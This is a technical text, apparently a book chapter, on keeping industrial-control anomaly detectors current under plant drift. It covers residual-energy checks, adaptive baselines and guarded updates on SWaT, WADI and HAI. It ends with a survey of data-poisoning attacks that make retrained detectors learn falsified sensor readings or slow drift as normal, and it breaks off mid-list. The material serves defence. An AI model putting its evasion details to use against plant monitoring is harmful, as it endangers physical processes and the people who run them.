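An attribution can lead an operator to a healthy device when the detector no longer fits the plant. When alarms become more frequent, an engineer has to find out which part of the detector no longer fits and whether the change in the plant is harmless enough to treat as normal.

### Three parts that age separately

A predict-and-compare detector's predicting model, alarm limit and normal reference can all go out of date. The normal reference is the stored size, spread and correlation of normal residuals, which the detector uses to turn new residuals into a score.

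| Part | Symptom when it is out of date | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm limit | Too many or too few alarms, though abnormal moments still score higher than normal ones | Recalculate the limit from recent normal scores |
| Normal reference | Predictions still follow the process, but the residuals have a new spread or offset, often on a few sensors | Recalculate the stored statistics from recent normal residuals |
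| Predicting model | Residuals follow a pattern, such as a miss that appears only while the pump runs | Correct the coefficient concerned, or retrain if nothing can be corrected singly |

Calculating a new limit takes minutes and changes nothing else, but a new model produces new residuals, so the reference and the limit both have to be recalculated.

Repairing the wrong part of the model can fail to stop false alarms. Suppose staff replace LIT101, the level gauge on tank T101, with a noisier one. GeCo's equation is still right because the tank has not changed, but its stored allowance of 0.28 mm suited the old gauge's noise of 0.2 mm. With noise of 0.35 mm, the residuals average 0.28 mm in size, so the running sum no longer tends to fall and will sooner or later cross almost any limit. Recalculating the allowance stops the alarms, whereas raising the limit only delays them.

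A repair can also bring the false-alarm rate back to normal and still leave the model poor at detecting attacks. Koistinen and colleagues took a model trained on SWaT's 2015 record and ran it on normal data from 2017. It raised three to four false alarms an hour, about ten times the planned rate, and the same few sensors kept causing them, especially the chemical analyser AIT201. When the researchers recalculated only the alarm limit from the 2017 data, the false-positive rate returned to its target on recordings from 2019. However, the model could no longer detect the attacks in those recordings effectively, and neither could a model retrained on the 2017 data. The 2019 recordings last about four hours each and contain 11 attacks between them, so they are a small test of detection.

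### Measuring how far the residuals have moved

Shi and colleagues built a procedure for finding the part that needs attention. It starts with a single number for each moment, which they call the covariance-normalised residual energy:

energy = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals at that moment, one per variable, and μ is the list of their averages in the normal training record. Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each residual and how much each pair varies together. Multiplying by its inverse gives more weight to a deviation that was rare in training than to an equally large one that was common.

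For example, suppose a detector has two residuals with a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation too high, the energy is 0.56. If one is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the energy is 5, because the two residuals normally move together.

When the reference fits, the energy of p residuals averages p/2. Dividing by p/2 therefore gives a figure near 1 for any detector. The check on the reference, which needs no attack labels, has three steps:

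1. Divide the recording into blocks of one hour.
2. Find the median energy in each block and divide it by p/2.
3. Take the median of the block values.

The engineer keeps the reference if the figure is below 3 and investigates an update if it is above 10. There is no recommendation for figures in between. A perfect reference would give a figure below 1, because the median of a skewed quantity lies below its mean. For two residuals with Gaussian noise, it would be about 0.7.

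The medians keep short attacks and spikes from affecting the result, since the figure rises only if energy is high for more than half the time in more than half of the hours. For the same reason, the check can miss a change that began in the last quarter of the recording or affects only a rare operating mode. A long enough attack raises the figure just as drift does.

### Fifteen trials

Shi and colleagues applied the check to stored residuals from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI. The detectors were GeCo; GDN, a graph network; FuSAGNet, which combines a learned graph with forecasting and reconstruction; TranAD, which reconstructs readings with a transformer; and NSIBF, which combines a neural model of the plant with a statistical filter.

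For each of the fifteen pairs, they compared a fixed reference with a guarded update, which keeps recalculating the reference from recent residuals but pauses while alarms are unusually frequent. They measured both by AUC, which is 0.5 when attack moments score no higher than normal ones and 1 when they always score higher.

| Record | Detector | Check value | Advice | AUC, fixed reference | Change after update |
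|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | GDN | 8,710 | Update | 0.814 | −0.012 |
| SWaT | FuSAGNet | 72.6 | Update | 0.848 | +0.073 |
| SWaT | TranAD | 2,150 | Update | 0.428 | −0.037 |
| SWaT | NSIBF | 62.5 | Update | 0.836 | −0.002 |
| SWaT | GeCo | 0.18 | Keep | 0.887 | −0.369 |
| WADI | GDN | 77.7 million | Update | 0.450 | +0.335 |
| WADI | FuSAGNet | 27.5 million | Update | 0.458 | +0.316 |
| WADI | TranAD | 21.5 million | Update | 0.583 | +0.204 |
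| WADI | NSIBF | 1.94 | Keep | 0.886 | −0.063 |
| WADI | GeCo | 0.005 | Keep | 0.675 | −0.097 |
| HAI | GDN | 0.90 | Keep | 0.889 | −0.054 |
| HAI | FuSAGNet | 1.02 | Keep | 0.897 | −0.086 |
| HAI | TranAD | 0.92 | Keep | 0.907 | −0.063 |
| HAI | NSIBF | 0.85 | Keep | 0.838 | −0.013 |
| HAI | GeCo | 0.18 | Keep | 0.865 | −0.003 |

The mean AUC was 0.751 with no updates, 0.759 with updates everywhere, and 0.809 with updates only where the check indicated them. All eight pairs with a "keep" result did worse after an update. Of the other seven, four improved, and the three that did not were all on SWaT.

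Three detectors on WADI account for 97% of the average gain from selective updates. Over the other ten pairs, on SWaT and HAI, the mean is 0.821 with no updates, 0.823 with selective updates and 0.764 with constant updates. On those two datasets, then, the check was useful mainly because it prevented harmful updates.

Shi and colleagues chose the boundaries of 3 and 10 after looking at the three GDN cases. On the other twelve pairs, selective updating still did best, with 0.805 against 0.759 for no updating and 0.747 for constant updating. But no pair fell between 3 and 10, and any boundaries between 1.94 and 62.5 would have led to the same fifteen decisions. An engineer can therefore trust the check at the extremes, but has little reason to treat 9 and 11 differently.

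A low value also does not mean that a detector is good. On WADI, GeCo had the lowest value of all but an AUC of only 0.675. Its reference fitted, but the energy of its residuals separated attacks from normal operation poorly.

### When a new limit is enough

Shi and colleagues tried two repairs for the false alarms that the training-period limit caused on SWaT. One recalculated only the limit, every hour, as the 99th percentile of the previous 12 hours. The other updated the reference as well. Each cell gives the share of attack moments flagged, then the share of normal moments flagged:

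| Detector | Training limit | New limit only | New limit and reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93.3%, 79.6% | 16.4%, 10.4% | 35.1%, 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 94.6%, 79.2% | 19.5%, 2.0% | 71.2%, 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93.4%, 78.3% | 1.0%, 2.2% | 7.1%, 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94.1%, 80.3% | 71.1%, 3.3% | 40.2%, 4.7% |
| GeCo | 68.8%, 1.3% | 16.2%, 0.7% | 5.2%, 1.2% |

The new limit alone worked better for NSIBF, while GDN and FuSAGNet also needed the new reference. TranAD gained almost nothing from either change, and its AUC stayed below chance, so the problem was in its scores. GeCo needed neither change, and both made it much worse.

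On WADI, changing only the scoring also achieved most of the gain from a full update, 80% to 91% for the three detectors that needed one. Shi and colleagues replaced each energy with its rank among the energies of the previous 12 hours and left the reference unchanged.

The limit can be wrong even when the reference passes the check. On HAI, GDN's check value was 0.90, but a limit set to flag 0.5% of normal moments flagged 2.19% of them in later data. At one decision every ten seconds, that is 189 flagged moments a day instead of 43. A different score, calculated from the same residuals, flagged 0.51%, close to its target, but caught only 38.4% of attack moments, against 72.1% for the first score. The score that caught more attacks therefore needed a new limit, and the engineer would have learned this only by counting flags on later normal data.

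### An attack that became normal

The losses on SWaT come largely from one attack of about ten hours, which makes up around 70% of the attack moments scored. Koistinen and colleagues identify the recording's dominant attack as one on pump P302, which the intruder shut off to stop the flow into tank T401. After several hours of such an attack, a 12-hour history is mostly attack data, so the attack looks normal.

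Ranking scores against that history lowered AUC by 0.19 to 0.22 for GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD. When Shi and colleagues left the long attack out of the evaluation, the same method raised AUC by up to 0.028. GeCo's AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to random guessing, after a reference update. Treating every rise in scores as drift can therefore hide a real attack within a day.

### Better predictions do not settle it

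Retraining the model is the most demanding repair, and lower prediction error does not show that detection improved. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable layer to GDN and trained it on normal HAI data, which cut the error on normal readings by 27.3%. Average precision, which summarises the share of flagged moments that are real attacks across all possible limits, was 0.573 before the change. It fell to 0.452 when they recalculated the reference from the new model's residuals, but rose to 0.593 when they kept the old reference.

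The drop is surprising because the new model's own reference should fit better. This is probably because smaller training residuals make the reference stricter, so ordinary differences between recordings count as large deviations. Such deviations rose sharply in two of the five HAI test recordings. After any retraining, the engineer should repeat the check on the reference and test detection with inserted disturbances.

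### How far to trust the check

Shi and colleagues judged all these cases in hindsight. The check value for SWaT summarises the whole recording, including hours of data that a live system would not yet have. A plant would have to calculate it over a trailing window, for example the last week. Shi and colleagues list such a version as future work.

The check also worked poorly on short batch processes, which run a fixed recipe from start to finish. On 24 recordings of a distillation plant from the NoBOOM collection, it recommended 17 updates, of which five helped, eight did harm and four made little difference. The researchers had shortened the blocks to five minutes and the update window to ten minutes, so it is unclear whether the shorter windows or the batch process caused the failure. On BATADAL's hourly data, the check recommended keeping the reference for all three trained copies of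 GDN, and updates changed AUC by at most 0.055 in either direction.

### Statistical tests for drift

General drift tests check for changes in either the data or the model's errors, and they need little enough computation to run on every sensor.

The Page-Hinkley test detects a rise in an average. It resembles the running sum in GeCo but compares each value with the average so far instead of a stored one:

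sum(*t*) = sum(*t*−1) + value(*t*) − average so far − δ

The test signals a change when the sum exceeds its lowest point so far by more than λ. Suppose the valve MV101 has closed 200 times, taking about 8 seconds each time, with δ at 0.5 and λ at 10. If closing suddenly takes 10 seconds, the sum grows by almost 1.5 each time and the test signals a change on the seventh slow closing. Some versions give old values less and less weight, so if a valve slows over five years, the average follows it and the test may never signal a change.

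ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no fixed window length. It keeps a window of recent values, scaled to between 0 and 1, and tries many ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. It drops the older part when the two averages differ by more than

√[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], where 1/m = 1/n₁ + 1/n₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the parts, n is their total, and δ is the accepted risk of a false signal. With a day of ten-second readings on each side and δ at 0.002, the averages must differ by 4.5% of the range to trigger a signal, or 45 mm for a gauge that covers 1,000 mm. The formula assumes independent values, so on raw process data the real risk of a false signal is higher than δ.

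Two-sample tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compare a stored reference window with a recent one. An engineer can measure how much pairs of ordinary weeks in the approved record differ and treat only a larger difference as a change, instead of relying on the p-value. In *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling*, Li, Malialis and colleagues (2026) run several such comparisons with windows of different lengths and adapt their models only when enough of the comparisons indicate a change, which reduces the effect of a false signal from any one window.

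All these tests show at best when a change happened and how large it was, and the same result can come from wear, a new setting or an intruder. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) adds that readings temporarily mix old and new patterns during a transition, which makes it hard to tell new normal behaviour from an anomaly. Drift tests usually assume that anomalies are rare, and anomaly detectors usually assume that normal behaviour is stable, but neither assumption holds in an ageing plant under attack.

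Some drift leaves the distribution of readings unchanged. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), which concerns network traffic, notes that such drift can still invalidate a detector. For example, if LIT101 develops a constant offset, the controller keeps its readings in the same range as before while the real level is lower. When Kravchik and Shabtai compared SWaT's training and test records, LIT101 had nearly the same distribution in both, while AIT201 had a very different one. That result is a reason to inspect AIT201, but it doesn't prove that LIT101 is accurate.

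A statistical method can identify a cause only from a list of candidates that someone supplies. Penacho Riveiros and colleagues build a model of the plant for each possible fault and choose the one that best explains the measurements. If the true state lies exactly between two of these models, neither scores better on average.

### Checks that separate drift from a fault or attack

The maintenance log is the quickest place to look. If a shift begins on the day staff replaced pump P101, the new pump could explain it, but so could a badly done repair. Calibration records show how fast an instrument usually drifts. If LIT101 was 2 mm off at each of the last three yearly calibrations, an error of 20 mm after one month is not ordinary ageing. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes calibration histories from nuclear plants in which good pressure transmitters typically hold their calibration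 for longer than the 18 to 24 months between checks. Cheaper instruments in dirty water may drift much faster, so a plant needs its own records.

Where several instruments measure the same thing, a plant can check them against one another. The usual procedure, described in *Online monitoring technology to extend calibration intervals of nuclear plant pressure transmitters* (Hashemian, 2021), is to average the readings and flag any that differs from the average by more than a set limit. If one of three level gauges reads 30 mm too high, the average is 10 mm too high. The bad gauge is 20 mm from the average and the good ones are 10 mm from it, so a limit of 15 mm singles out the bad one. With two gauges, both are 15 mm from the average, so the method cannot show which is wrong. It also fails if all the gauges drift in the same direction. The NRC compared several monitoring models on four water-level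 transmitters in a steam generator, one of which had actually drifted. A plant with spare gauges could compare models in the same way, using its own past gauge failures.

Where there is no spare instrument to check a reading against, a portable one can be used. US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspectors compare a plant's flow reading with their own instantaneous measurement, and EPA's *Wastewater Flow Measurement* (2015) accepts a difference of up to 10%. A meter could pass this check and still upset the water balance, since a 5% error in one of T101's flow meters is enough to do so.

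Measuring on site also bypasses the network. If a dip reading matches the gauge's own display but not the control-room screen, a wrong scaling factor or an intruder is causing an error between the gauge and the screen. The security staff should know about this before anyone updates the detector.

A mass balance distinguishes a worn device from a faulty meter. Suppose FIT201, the meter on the tank's outlet, drops from 2.0 to 1.8 m³ per hour while P101 runs. If the tank level also falls 10% more slowly, the balance still holds, and the pump is moving less water. If the level falls as fast as before, the meter is wrong or water is leaking out before the meter.

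Neighbouring sensors are especially useful for detecting attacks, because each stage of SWaT has its own controller and an intruder may control only one. In the frozen-gauge attack that Adepu and Mathur describe, the tank could no longer supply the pump once the real level fell to about 150 mm, and FIT201 in the next stage showed no flow although the pump was on. An ageing gauge does not produce this combination, and an operator who sees it should stop the pump before looking for the cause.

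If doubt remains, staff can briefly operate a device and watch the response. With the level midway between its marks, they shut MV101 and stop P101 for ten minutes. The level stays constant if the tank is not leaking, but a leak of 0.05 mm per second lowers it by 30 mm. They then open the valve at an unscheduled time, and the reading should rise at once. A frozen sensor's reading will not move, and a replayed recording of an earlier day will not match the command. The test can therefore expose the replay attack that no detector in Blakely's study caught. The control room has to approve the test, and if staff suspect an intruder they should operate the valve and pump by hand.

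### From symptom to decision on tank T101

Suppose the plant checks the water balance over each pump run, which lasts about 12 minutes. In normal operation, the unexplained change in level averages zero, with a standard deviation of 3 mm, and the alarm limit is 8 mm. Since 3 March, in nearly every run, the level has fallen about 14 mm more than the measured flows explain. While the pump is off, the balance is as accurate as before.

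With a single residual, the energy of a typical run is ½ × (14/3)², or 10.9, which is 22 times the expected value of ½. This ratio is well above 10, so the reference needs a closer look. However, the mismatch appears only when water flows out, so the fault lies in the outflow term of the equation or in something it describes. This is a reason not to update the reference quickly. Widening the limit to 20 mm would stop the alarm but hide any real loss of that size, and a new reference with an average of −14 mm would do much the same.

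Three causes fit equally well. FIT201 may read 5% low, the pipe between the tank and the meter may leak under pressure, or an intruder may be reducing the reported flow. Physical checks give different results for each:

| Check | Meter reads low | Pipe leaks before the meter | Reading falsified on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter's own display | 1.9, same as the screen | 1.9, same as the screen | 2.0, while the screen shows 1.9 |
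| Portable meter beside FIT201 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Backup pump P102 instead of P101 | Mismatch stays | Mismatch stops if the leak is on P101's branch | Mismatch stays |

The log shows no work on the tank or pipe in March, and FIT201's last calibration was 26 months ago. The display and the screen both show 1.9. A portable meter with an accuracy of 2% reads 2.0, the mismatch stays when P102 runs, and the pipe is dry. An intruder could also have changed the scaling inside the meter, so staff compare its settings with the last calibration certificate. The settings match, and together these checks show that the meter has drifted.

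The best repair is to recalibrate FIT201 and leave the model, reference and limit alone. If that has to wait for the next shutdown, the engineer changes only the outflow coefficient, from 0.197 to 0.207, because each unit the meter now reports stands for about 5% more water. Before the new coefficient goes live, the engineer tests it on the pump runs since 3 March. If the unexplained change does not return to about zero, the diagnosis was wrong and the old coefficient stays. Otherwise, the engineer records the reason for the new value and the date, and restores the old value after the calibration.

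## Updating without learning a slow fault or attack as normal

When FIT201 drifted, staff checked the meter and an engineer corrected one coefficient by hand. Staff cannot do this every month for a hundred ageing instruments, so many detectors update themselves from recent data. That data can include a slow leak or falsified gauge readings, which the detector cannot distinguish from normal operation. How much harm this does depends mainly on how far back the detector's data goes and which parameters it is allowed to change.

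### Moving windows and exponential forgetting

The simplest method recalculates the averages, spreads and correlations at fixed intervals from a moving window of recent rows. Shi and colleagues keep 12 hours of residuals and refit the normal reference every hour. They leave out the latest hour and clip each residual to the range between the window's 1st and 99th percentiles, so that a few extreme values cannot distort the result. At one row every ten seconds, 12 hours is 4,320 rows, and the refit should take an ordinary computer well under a second.

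Exponential forgetting stores no past rows at all. After each new reading, the program moves the stored average a small step towards it:

new average = old average + *r* × (reading − old average)

If the average flow while P101 runs is 2.00 m³ per hour, *r* is 0.01 and the next reading is 1.90, the average becomes 1.999. The program updates the covariance of any two readings in the same way:

new covariance = (1 − *r*) × old covariance + *r* × (deviation of one reading × deviation of the other)

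The forgetting rate *r* gives a memory of 1/*r* updates, after which a reading's influence has fallen to about 37% of what it was. For 48 residuals, the program stores 48 averages and 1,176 variances and covariances, compared with more than 200,000 numbers for the 12-hour window. But if staff discover that last Tuesday's data came from a leaking tank, they can delete those rows from a window and refit. An exponential average has already blended them in, so staff have to restore a saved copy from Monday.

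### Recursive PCA

A PCA model has more to update, because its components depend on all the correlations. *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2000) addresses the false alarms that a fixed model raises when a real process changes slowly and normally. A single row of data barely changes the correlations, so recalculating everything after each row is wasteful. The paper's algorithms update the correlation matrix recursively and then use numerical shortcuts to adjust the components.

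An appendix to *Monitoring nonstationary processes based on recursive cointegration analysis and elastic weight consolidation* (2021) sets out one version, which runs once per row:

1. Move each sensor's mean towards the new reading, as above.
2. Move its variance in the same way, and rescale the reading with the new values.
3. Multiply the rescaled row by the loadings to get a score for each component.
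4. Adjust each component's variance for the new score.
5. Rotate the loadings slightly, to account for scores that were large together.

With 48 sensors, the last step takes about 110,000 multiplications, which a small computer can do in a fraction of a millisecond. The rotation is an approximation and its errors can add up, so it is sensible to recalculate the components from stored data occasionally.

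In that appendix, the old mean gets a weight of *k*/(*k* + 1) at the *k*th update, so the new mean is the plain average of every row so far. The paper calls this weight a forgetting factor, but old rows count as much as new ones. If staff recalibrate a gauge after a year, the model takes another year to absorb even half of the step. A constant forgetting factor *r* avoids this but has the weakness derived below.

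Some of the evidence that adaptive PCA helps comes from wastewater treatment. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* describes work by Kazor and colleagues on a pH fault that followed a seasonal change in the incoming water. On that one fault, adaptive PCA with earlier readings as extra columns did much better than conventional PCA, and as well as nonlinear methods that needed more computing. *An improved approach for fault detection* builds a similar model on a moving window and uses a statistical criterion to choose how many past readings to include for each variable.

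### Retraining part of a neural network

Retraining a whole network changes thousands of weights, so several methods change only a few. One method freezes the trained network and inserts a small trainable part, called an adapter. The program keeps the original weights, so an engineer can undo the update by deleting the adapter. Shi and colleagues added an adapter with 16 internal units to GDN, but it improved detection only while the old normal reference stayed in place.

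*DAICS*, by Abdelaty, Doriguzzi-Corin and Siracusa, retrains even less, and only when a person asks for it. Its network has shared layers that read every sensor and actuator, followed by a separate output section for each group of sensors. When a technician marks an alarm as false, the program retrains only the section that raised it, with 100 passes over a batch of 32 one-second samples. This takes about 400 milliseconds on SWaT and 800 on WADI.

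For on/off devices, the program uses a list rather than a neural network. The list contains every combination of actuator states in the normal record, 146 for SWaT and 2,001 for WADI, and the program flags any combination not on it. The first switch to the backup pump P102 therefore raises an alarm. When the technician marks the alarm as false, the new combination is added to the list.

| | SWaT, no retraining | SWaT, retraining | WADI, no retraining | WADI, retraining |
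|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,251 | 645 | 684 | 226 |
| F1 | 0.777 | 0.889 | 0.562 | 0.804 |

The retraining works, but it still left 645 false alarms on SWaT, or 6.6 an hour. That is 158 a day, more than the 144 recommended for a whole console. When Abdelaty and colleagues held each alarm back until it had lasted 20 seconds, the rate fell to 0.95 an hour, but the detector caught 28 attacks instead of 33. The method also assumes that the technician recognises false alarms, and the experiment doesn't test what happens otherwise. If a tired technician marks a real attack as a false alarm with one click, the network learns half a minute of that attack as normal in less than a second.

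### Adapting while running

Some detectors adjust to each batch of incoming data without human input, which machine-learning researchers call test-time adaptation. DAICS adjusts its alarm limit this way. A second, small network forecasts the normal prediction error from recent errors, and the limit is that forecast plus a fixed allowance. This network takes a training step after every batch of readings, so the limit follows the noise in the plant.

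*Unsupervised Incremental Learning with Dual Concept Drift Detection for Identifying Anomalous Sequences* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2024) adapts an entire autoencoder. The program stores a window of recent readings that the model itself judged normal, and retrains the model once new readings have replaced a set share of the window. It flags readings whose error exceeds the window's average error by more than two standard deviations. It also runs two drift tests, one on the readings judged normal and one on the flagged readings. When the flagged readings differ enough from a stored reference set, the program discards the old model and trains a new one on those flagged readings.

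Updating the model is the right response when a plant changes over to a new product but the wrong one when a pipe bursts, and the data may look alike in both cases. Li and colleagues note that a leak in a water network can last for days or weeks, that a detector can mistake it for drift, and that telling the two apart is an open problem even with labelled data.

*Real-Time Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Industrial IoT Environments* (Raeiszadeh, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) combines regular updates with a window whose length changes with the data. It reports an AUC of up to 0.897, but the test data come from computer networks, so the result is weak evidence for how the method would perform on pumps and valves. A plant that wants to update its model during operation has to gather its own evidence.

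### The speed limit

Suppose the plant fits a second level gauge to T101. The difference between the two gauges should stay constant, so the detector keeps an exponential average of it and raises an alarm when the difference is more than 5 mm from that average. Now LIT101 starts to lose its calibration, and its reading rises by *s* millimetres with every update. At each update the difference moves *s* further from the baseline, while the baseline closes a share *r* of the existing gap:

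next residual = (1 − *r*) × residual + *s*

The residual grows until the two effects balance, which happens when *r* × residual = *s*. From then on it stays at

residual = *s* / *r*

It never gets any larger, however far the gauge drifts. The detector therefore never flags a steady drift slower than

*s* = *r* × alarm limit

With one update a minute, a 12-hour memory means an *r* of 1/720. The fastest hidden drift is 5/720 mm a minute, or 10 mm a day. The last column of the table covers the worst case, a reading that is too high. It assumes that valve MV101 opens at a reported 500 mm and that the pump runs dry at a true level of about 150 mm, so an error of 350 mm is enough to cause this.

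| Memory | Forgetting rate *r* | Fastest hidden drift | Time until the pump runs dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 1/720 | 10 mm a day | 35 days |
| 5 days | 1/7,200 | 1 mm a day | 350 days |
| 30 days | 1/43,200 | 0.17 mm a day | almost 6 years |

With the 5-day memory, the pump would fail about two weeks before the next yearly calibration.

How often the program updates does not affect how much drift it can hide. The hidden drift per day is the limit divided by the memory in days, so updating every second with a 12-hour memory still hides 10 mm a day. A plain moving window is worse than an exponential average of the same nominal length because its average lies only half a window back, so a 12-hour window hides 20 mm a day. The one-hour gap that Shi and colleagues leave before each refit reduces this to about 17 mm a day.

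Noise helps the detector a little. If the difference has a noise of 1 mm and the drift has pushed the average residual to 4 mm, about one reading in six exceeds the 5 mm limit, so alarms begin before the average reaches the limit. A detector that also adapts its limit can lose this advantage, because the extra spread and exceedances raise the limit too.

Public attack data do not test any of this. A SWaT attack that Abdelaty and colleagues describe lowered a level reading by 0.5 mm a second, over 4,000 times the rate of change that a model with a 12-hour memory would learn as normal.

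### What fouling implies for the memory

Normal ageing limits how long the memory of an adaptive baseline can be. For example, the flow through FIT201 is normally 2.0 m³ per hour while P101 runs. If the alarm limit is 0.1 m³ per hour either side of the baseline and deposits in the outlet pipe lower the flow by 0.002 m³ per hour each day, a fixed baseline would raise an alarm after 50 days. An adaptive baseline with a memory of *T* days settles 0.002 × *T* above the current flow, so fouling alone does not reach the limit as long as *T* is below 50 days.

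The engineer then decides which decline is too fast to be fouling. If that is twice the expected rate, or 0.004 a day, the residual of such a decline has to reach the limit, and

shortest safe memory = alarm limit / slowest decline that counts as a fault

which gives 0.1/0.004, or 25 days. Any shorter memory hides declines that fouling cannot explain. At 12 hours the flow could fall by 0.2 a day, and the pump could lose its entire output in ten days without an alarm.

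A memory of 30 days fits between the two bounds, but ordinary fouling uses up 0.06 of the 0.1 limit, which leaves only 0.04 for noise. If the plant's noise is larger than that, the engineer can subtract the expected change before the data reach the detector. *Long-Term Statistical Process Monitoring of an Ultrafiltration Water Treatment Process* describes the method. It divides the variables into explanatory and monitored ones, fits a model that predicts each monitored variable from the explanatory ones, and monitors the residuals. For P101, the explanatory variables could be the days since the last pipe cleaning and the water temperature. Ordinary fouling then leaves almost no residual, and the memory can be months long. The engineer's estimate of the fouling rate has to be roughly right, and a new pipe needs a new estimate.

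A detector with a short memory also forgets rare operating modes. If P102 runs for one day every three months, a detector with a 5-day memory has lost nearly everything about it by the next run and raises the old false alarm again. The remedy is to keep a separate baseline for each mode and update it only while the plant is in that mode. *A Holistic Evaluation* mentions Odom and colleagues' version of adaptive PCA, which splits a wastewater plant into subsystems and takes the operating state of each into account. For neural networks, elastic weight consolidation penalizes changes during retraining to the weights that mattered most for earlier data.

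### Pausing updates while alarms are frequent

A guarded update is the obvious protection. In the version by Shi and colleagues, the program skips a refit if the detector flagged more than 20% of the previous hour. After 24 skipped refits in a row, it refits anyway, because otherwise a permanent change in the plant would block updates forever.

The guard helped some detectors on SWaT and did nothing for others. Each cell gives the AUC, and the recording includes the ten-hour attack:

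| Detector | Update every hour | Guarded update |
|---|---|---|
| FuSAGNet | 0.709 | 0.920 |
| GDN | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| NSIBF | 0.823 | 0.834 |
| TranAD | 0.391 | 0.391 |
| GeCo | 0.518 | 0.518 |

For TranAD and GeCo, the results with and without the guard are equal to three decimals, so the guard probably never paused updates when it mattered. This may be because it freezes the reference but not the alarm limit, which is the 99.5th percentile of the last 12 hours of scores. A fault with steady scores could raise that limit once it fills 0.5% of the window, which takes less than four minutes. Few scores would then exceed the limit, and updates would resume. A plant that builds such a guard should freeze the limit as well as the reference.

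If T101 leaks all weekend and nobody responds, the 24-hour maximum means that a model with this kind of guard will learn the leak as normal by Sunday. The stricter method in *An improved weighted recursive PCA algorithm for adaptive fault detection* updates the model when the false-alarm rate rises, but only if staff know that the plant is healthy.

A guard does not protect against slow drift. A gauge that drifts more slowly than the speed limit raises no alarms, so the guard does not pause updating.

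### Learning only from older data

Another option is for the program to learn only from data at least a week old, which gives staff a week to notice a fault and remove it from the record. The delay also adds to the memory in the speed-limit formula. With a 12-hour memory and a one-week delay, the baseline is 7.5 days behind, and the fastest drift that can stay hidden falls from 10 mm a day to 0.67.

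The delay makes the detector slower to adapt to legitimate changes. If staff replace P101 on Monday with a pump that moves more water, the detector flags the new flow as abnormal until the following week, unless somebody resets the baseline by hand. A one-week delay also doesn't protect against a fault that would take staff more than a month to find.

### A fixed anchor model

A fixed copy of the approved model, the anchor, can run alongside the adaptive one. For the two gauges on T101, the anchor is the difference between their readings on the day of the last calibration. Its residual is the total drift since then, so even a very slow drift becomes detectable given enough time.

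An anchor needs a wide limit because it also reacts to every harmless change. The SWaT model did this when Koistinen and colleagues ran it unchanged on later data. A limit of 20 mm would be reasonable for the gauges, and messages about exceeding it belong on the maintenance list.

When a plant combines the two models, the anchor has to be able to raise a message alone. The detector that Li and colleagues published in 2026 uses several autoencoders, each trained on a window of a different length, and raises an alarm only when enough of them agree. That rule is wrong for slow drift, because the network with the longest window may be the only one that still shows a residual, and it cannot trigger the alarm by itself.

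### A cap on total change

The program can add up how far updates have moved each number in the baseline since the last physical calibration and freeze the baseline when the total reaches a limit based on the calibration history. For a gauge that is usually 2 mm off after a year, 5 mm is a generous limit. The program then prompts operators to calibrate the gauge, and only calibration resets the count. With an alarm limit of another 5 mm, the gauge can be wrong by at most about 10 mm before the detector raises an alarm, whatever the memory. A cap on each single step, like the one in the spacecraft detector, does not limit the total error in this way.

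The cap depends on correct calibration. If a technician adjusts LIT101 against a faulty reference instrument, the count resets and the error stays hidden for another year.

### Physical relations the update may not break

Some numbers in a readable model have a meaning that new data should never change. In the equation for LIT101, the coefficient on the current level is 1, and the two flow coefficients should imply floor areas that agree to within, say, 5%. If the engineer sets both flow coefficients to match the measured floor area, the constant should be close to zero, and a limit of 0.005 mm a second either way is fair. If a leak then makes a nightly refit give a constant of −0.05, that is ten times the limit, so the old equation stays. A leak of less than 0.005 mm a second, which is 18 mm or about 26 litres an hour, could still pass this check.

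The rule would also have blocked the repair for the drifting FIT201, because the coefficients of 0.207 for the outflow and 0.192 for the inflow imply floor areas of 1.34 and 1.45 m², about 7% apart. It should block the repair in this case, since someone should check a meter in person when it changes that much. The engineer can then allow the repair as an exception.

The water balance cannot detect a gauge that drifts 1 mm a day, so a model can be updated to accept that drift as normal without breaking any of these relations.

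### Two slow drifts against every defence

The table shows when staff first hear about a drift in LIT101, assuming the two gauges on T101, an alarm limit of 5 mm and an exponential memory of 12 hours.

| Defence | Drift of 1 mm a day | Drift of 0.1 mm a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| Guarded update | Never | Never |
| Data at least a week old | Day 5 | Never |
| Anchor with a 20 mm limit | Day 20 | Day 200 |
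| Cap of 5 mm on total change | Day 6 | Day 51 |
| Water balance | Never | Never |

Only the anchor and the cap detect the slower drift, and both need someone to have measured the true level at some point. The guard and the water balance are still useful because they deal with faults not in the table, such as a ten-hour attack or a leak.

### When someone contaminates the data on purpose

Everything so far applies to both ageing gauges and intruders, but an intruder can choose how fast the readings change. Researchers began studying this problem in retrained industrial detectors around 2020, and the first result was reassuring. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) reports that an autoencoder resisted contamination in all ten relevant attacks in the SWaT data. The paper suggests that detectors of physical processes are more robust to contamination than malware detectors or image classifiers.

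Later the same year, however, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*) found that an intruder who falsifies sensor readings while a detector is retraining can, in some cases, make it accept a later attack as normal. Although they assumed the intruder had full knowledge of the detector, most of the attacks needed long stretches of falsified data, often more than the original training record, which would be hard to keep up unnoticed in a working plant. They tested only autoencoders, on recorded data rather than in a live plant. A follow-up, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, added a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process and reported that a process under active control is a difficult target. A plausible reason is that the controllers respond to false readings, and their response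 shows up elsewhere in the plant.

Kravchik and colleagues tested three countermeasures, and all of them are cheap:

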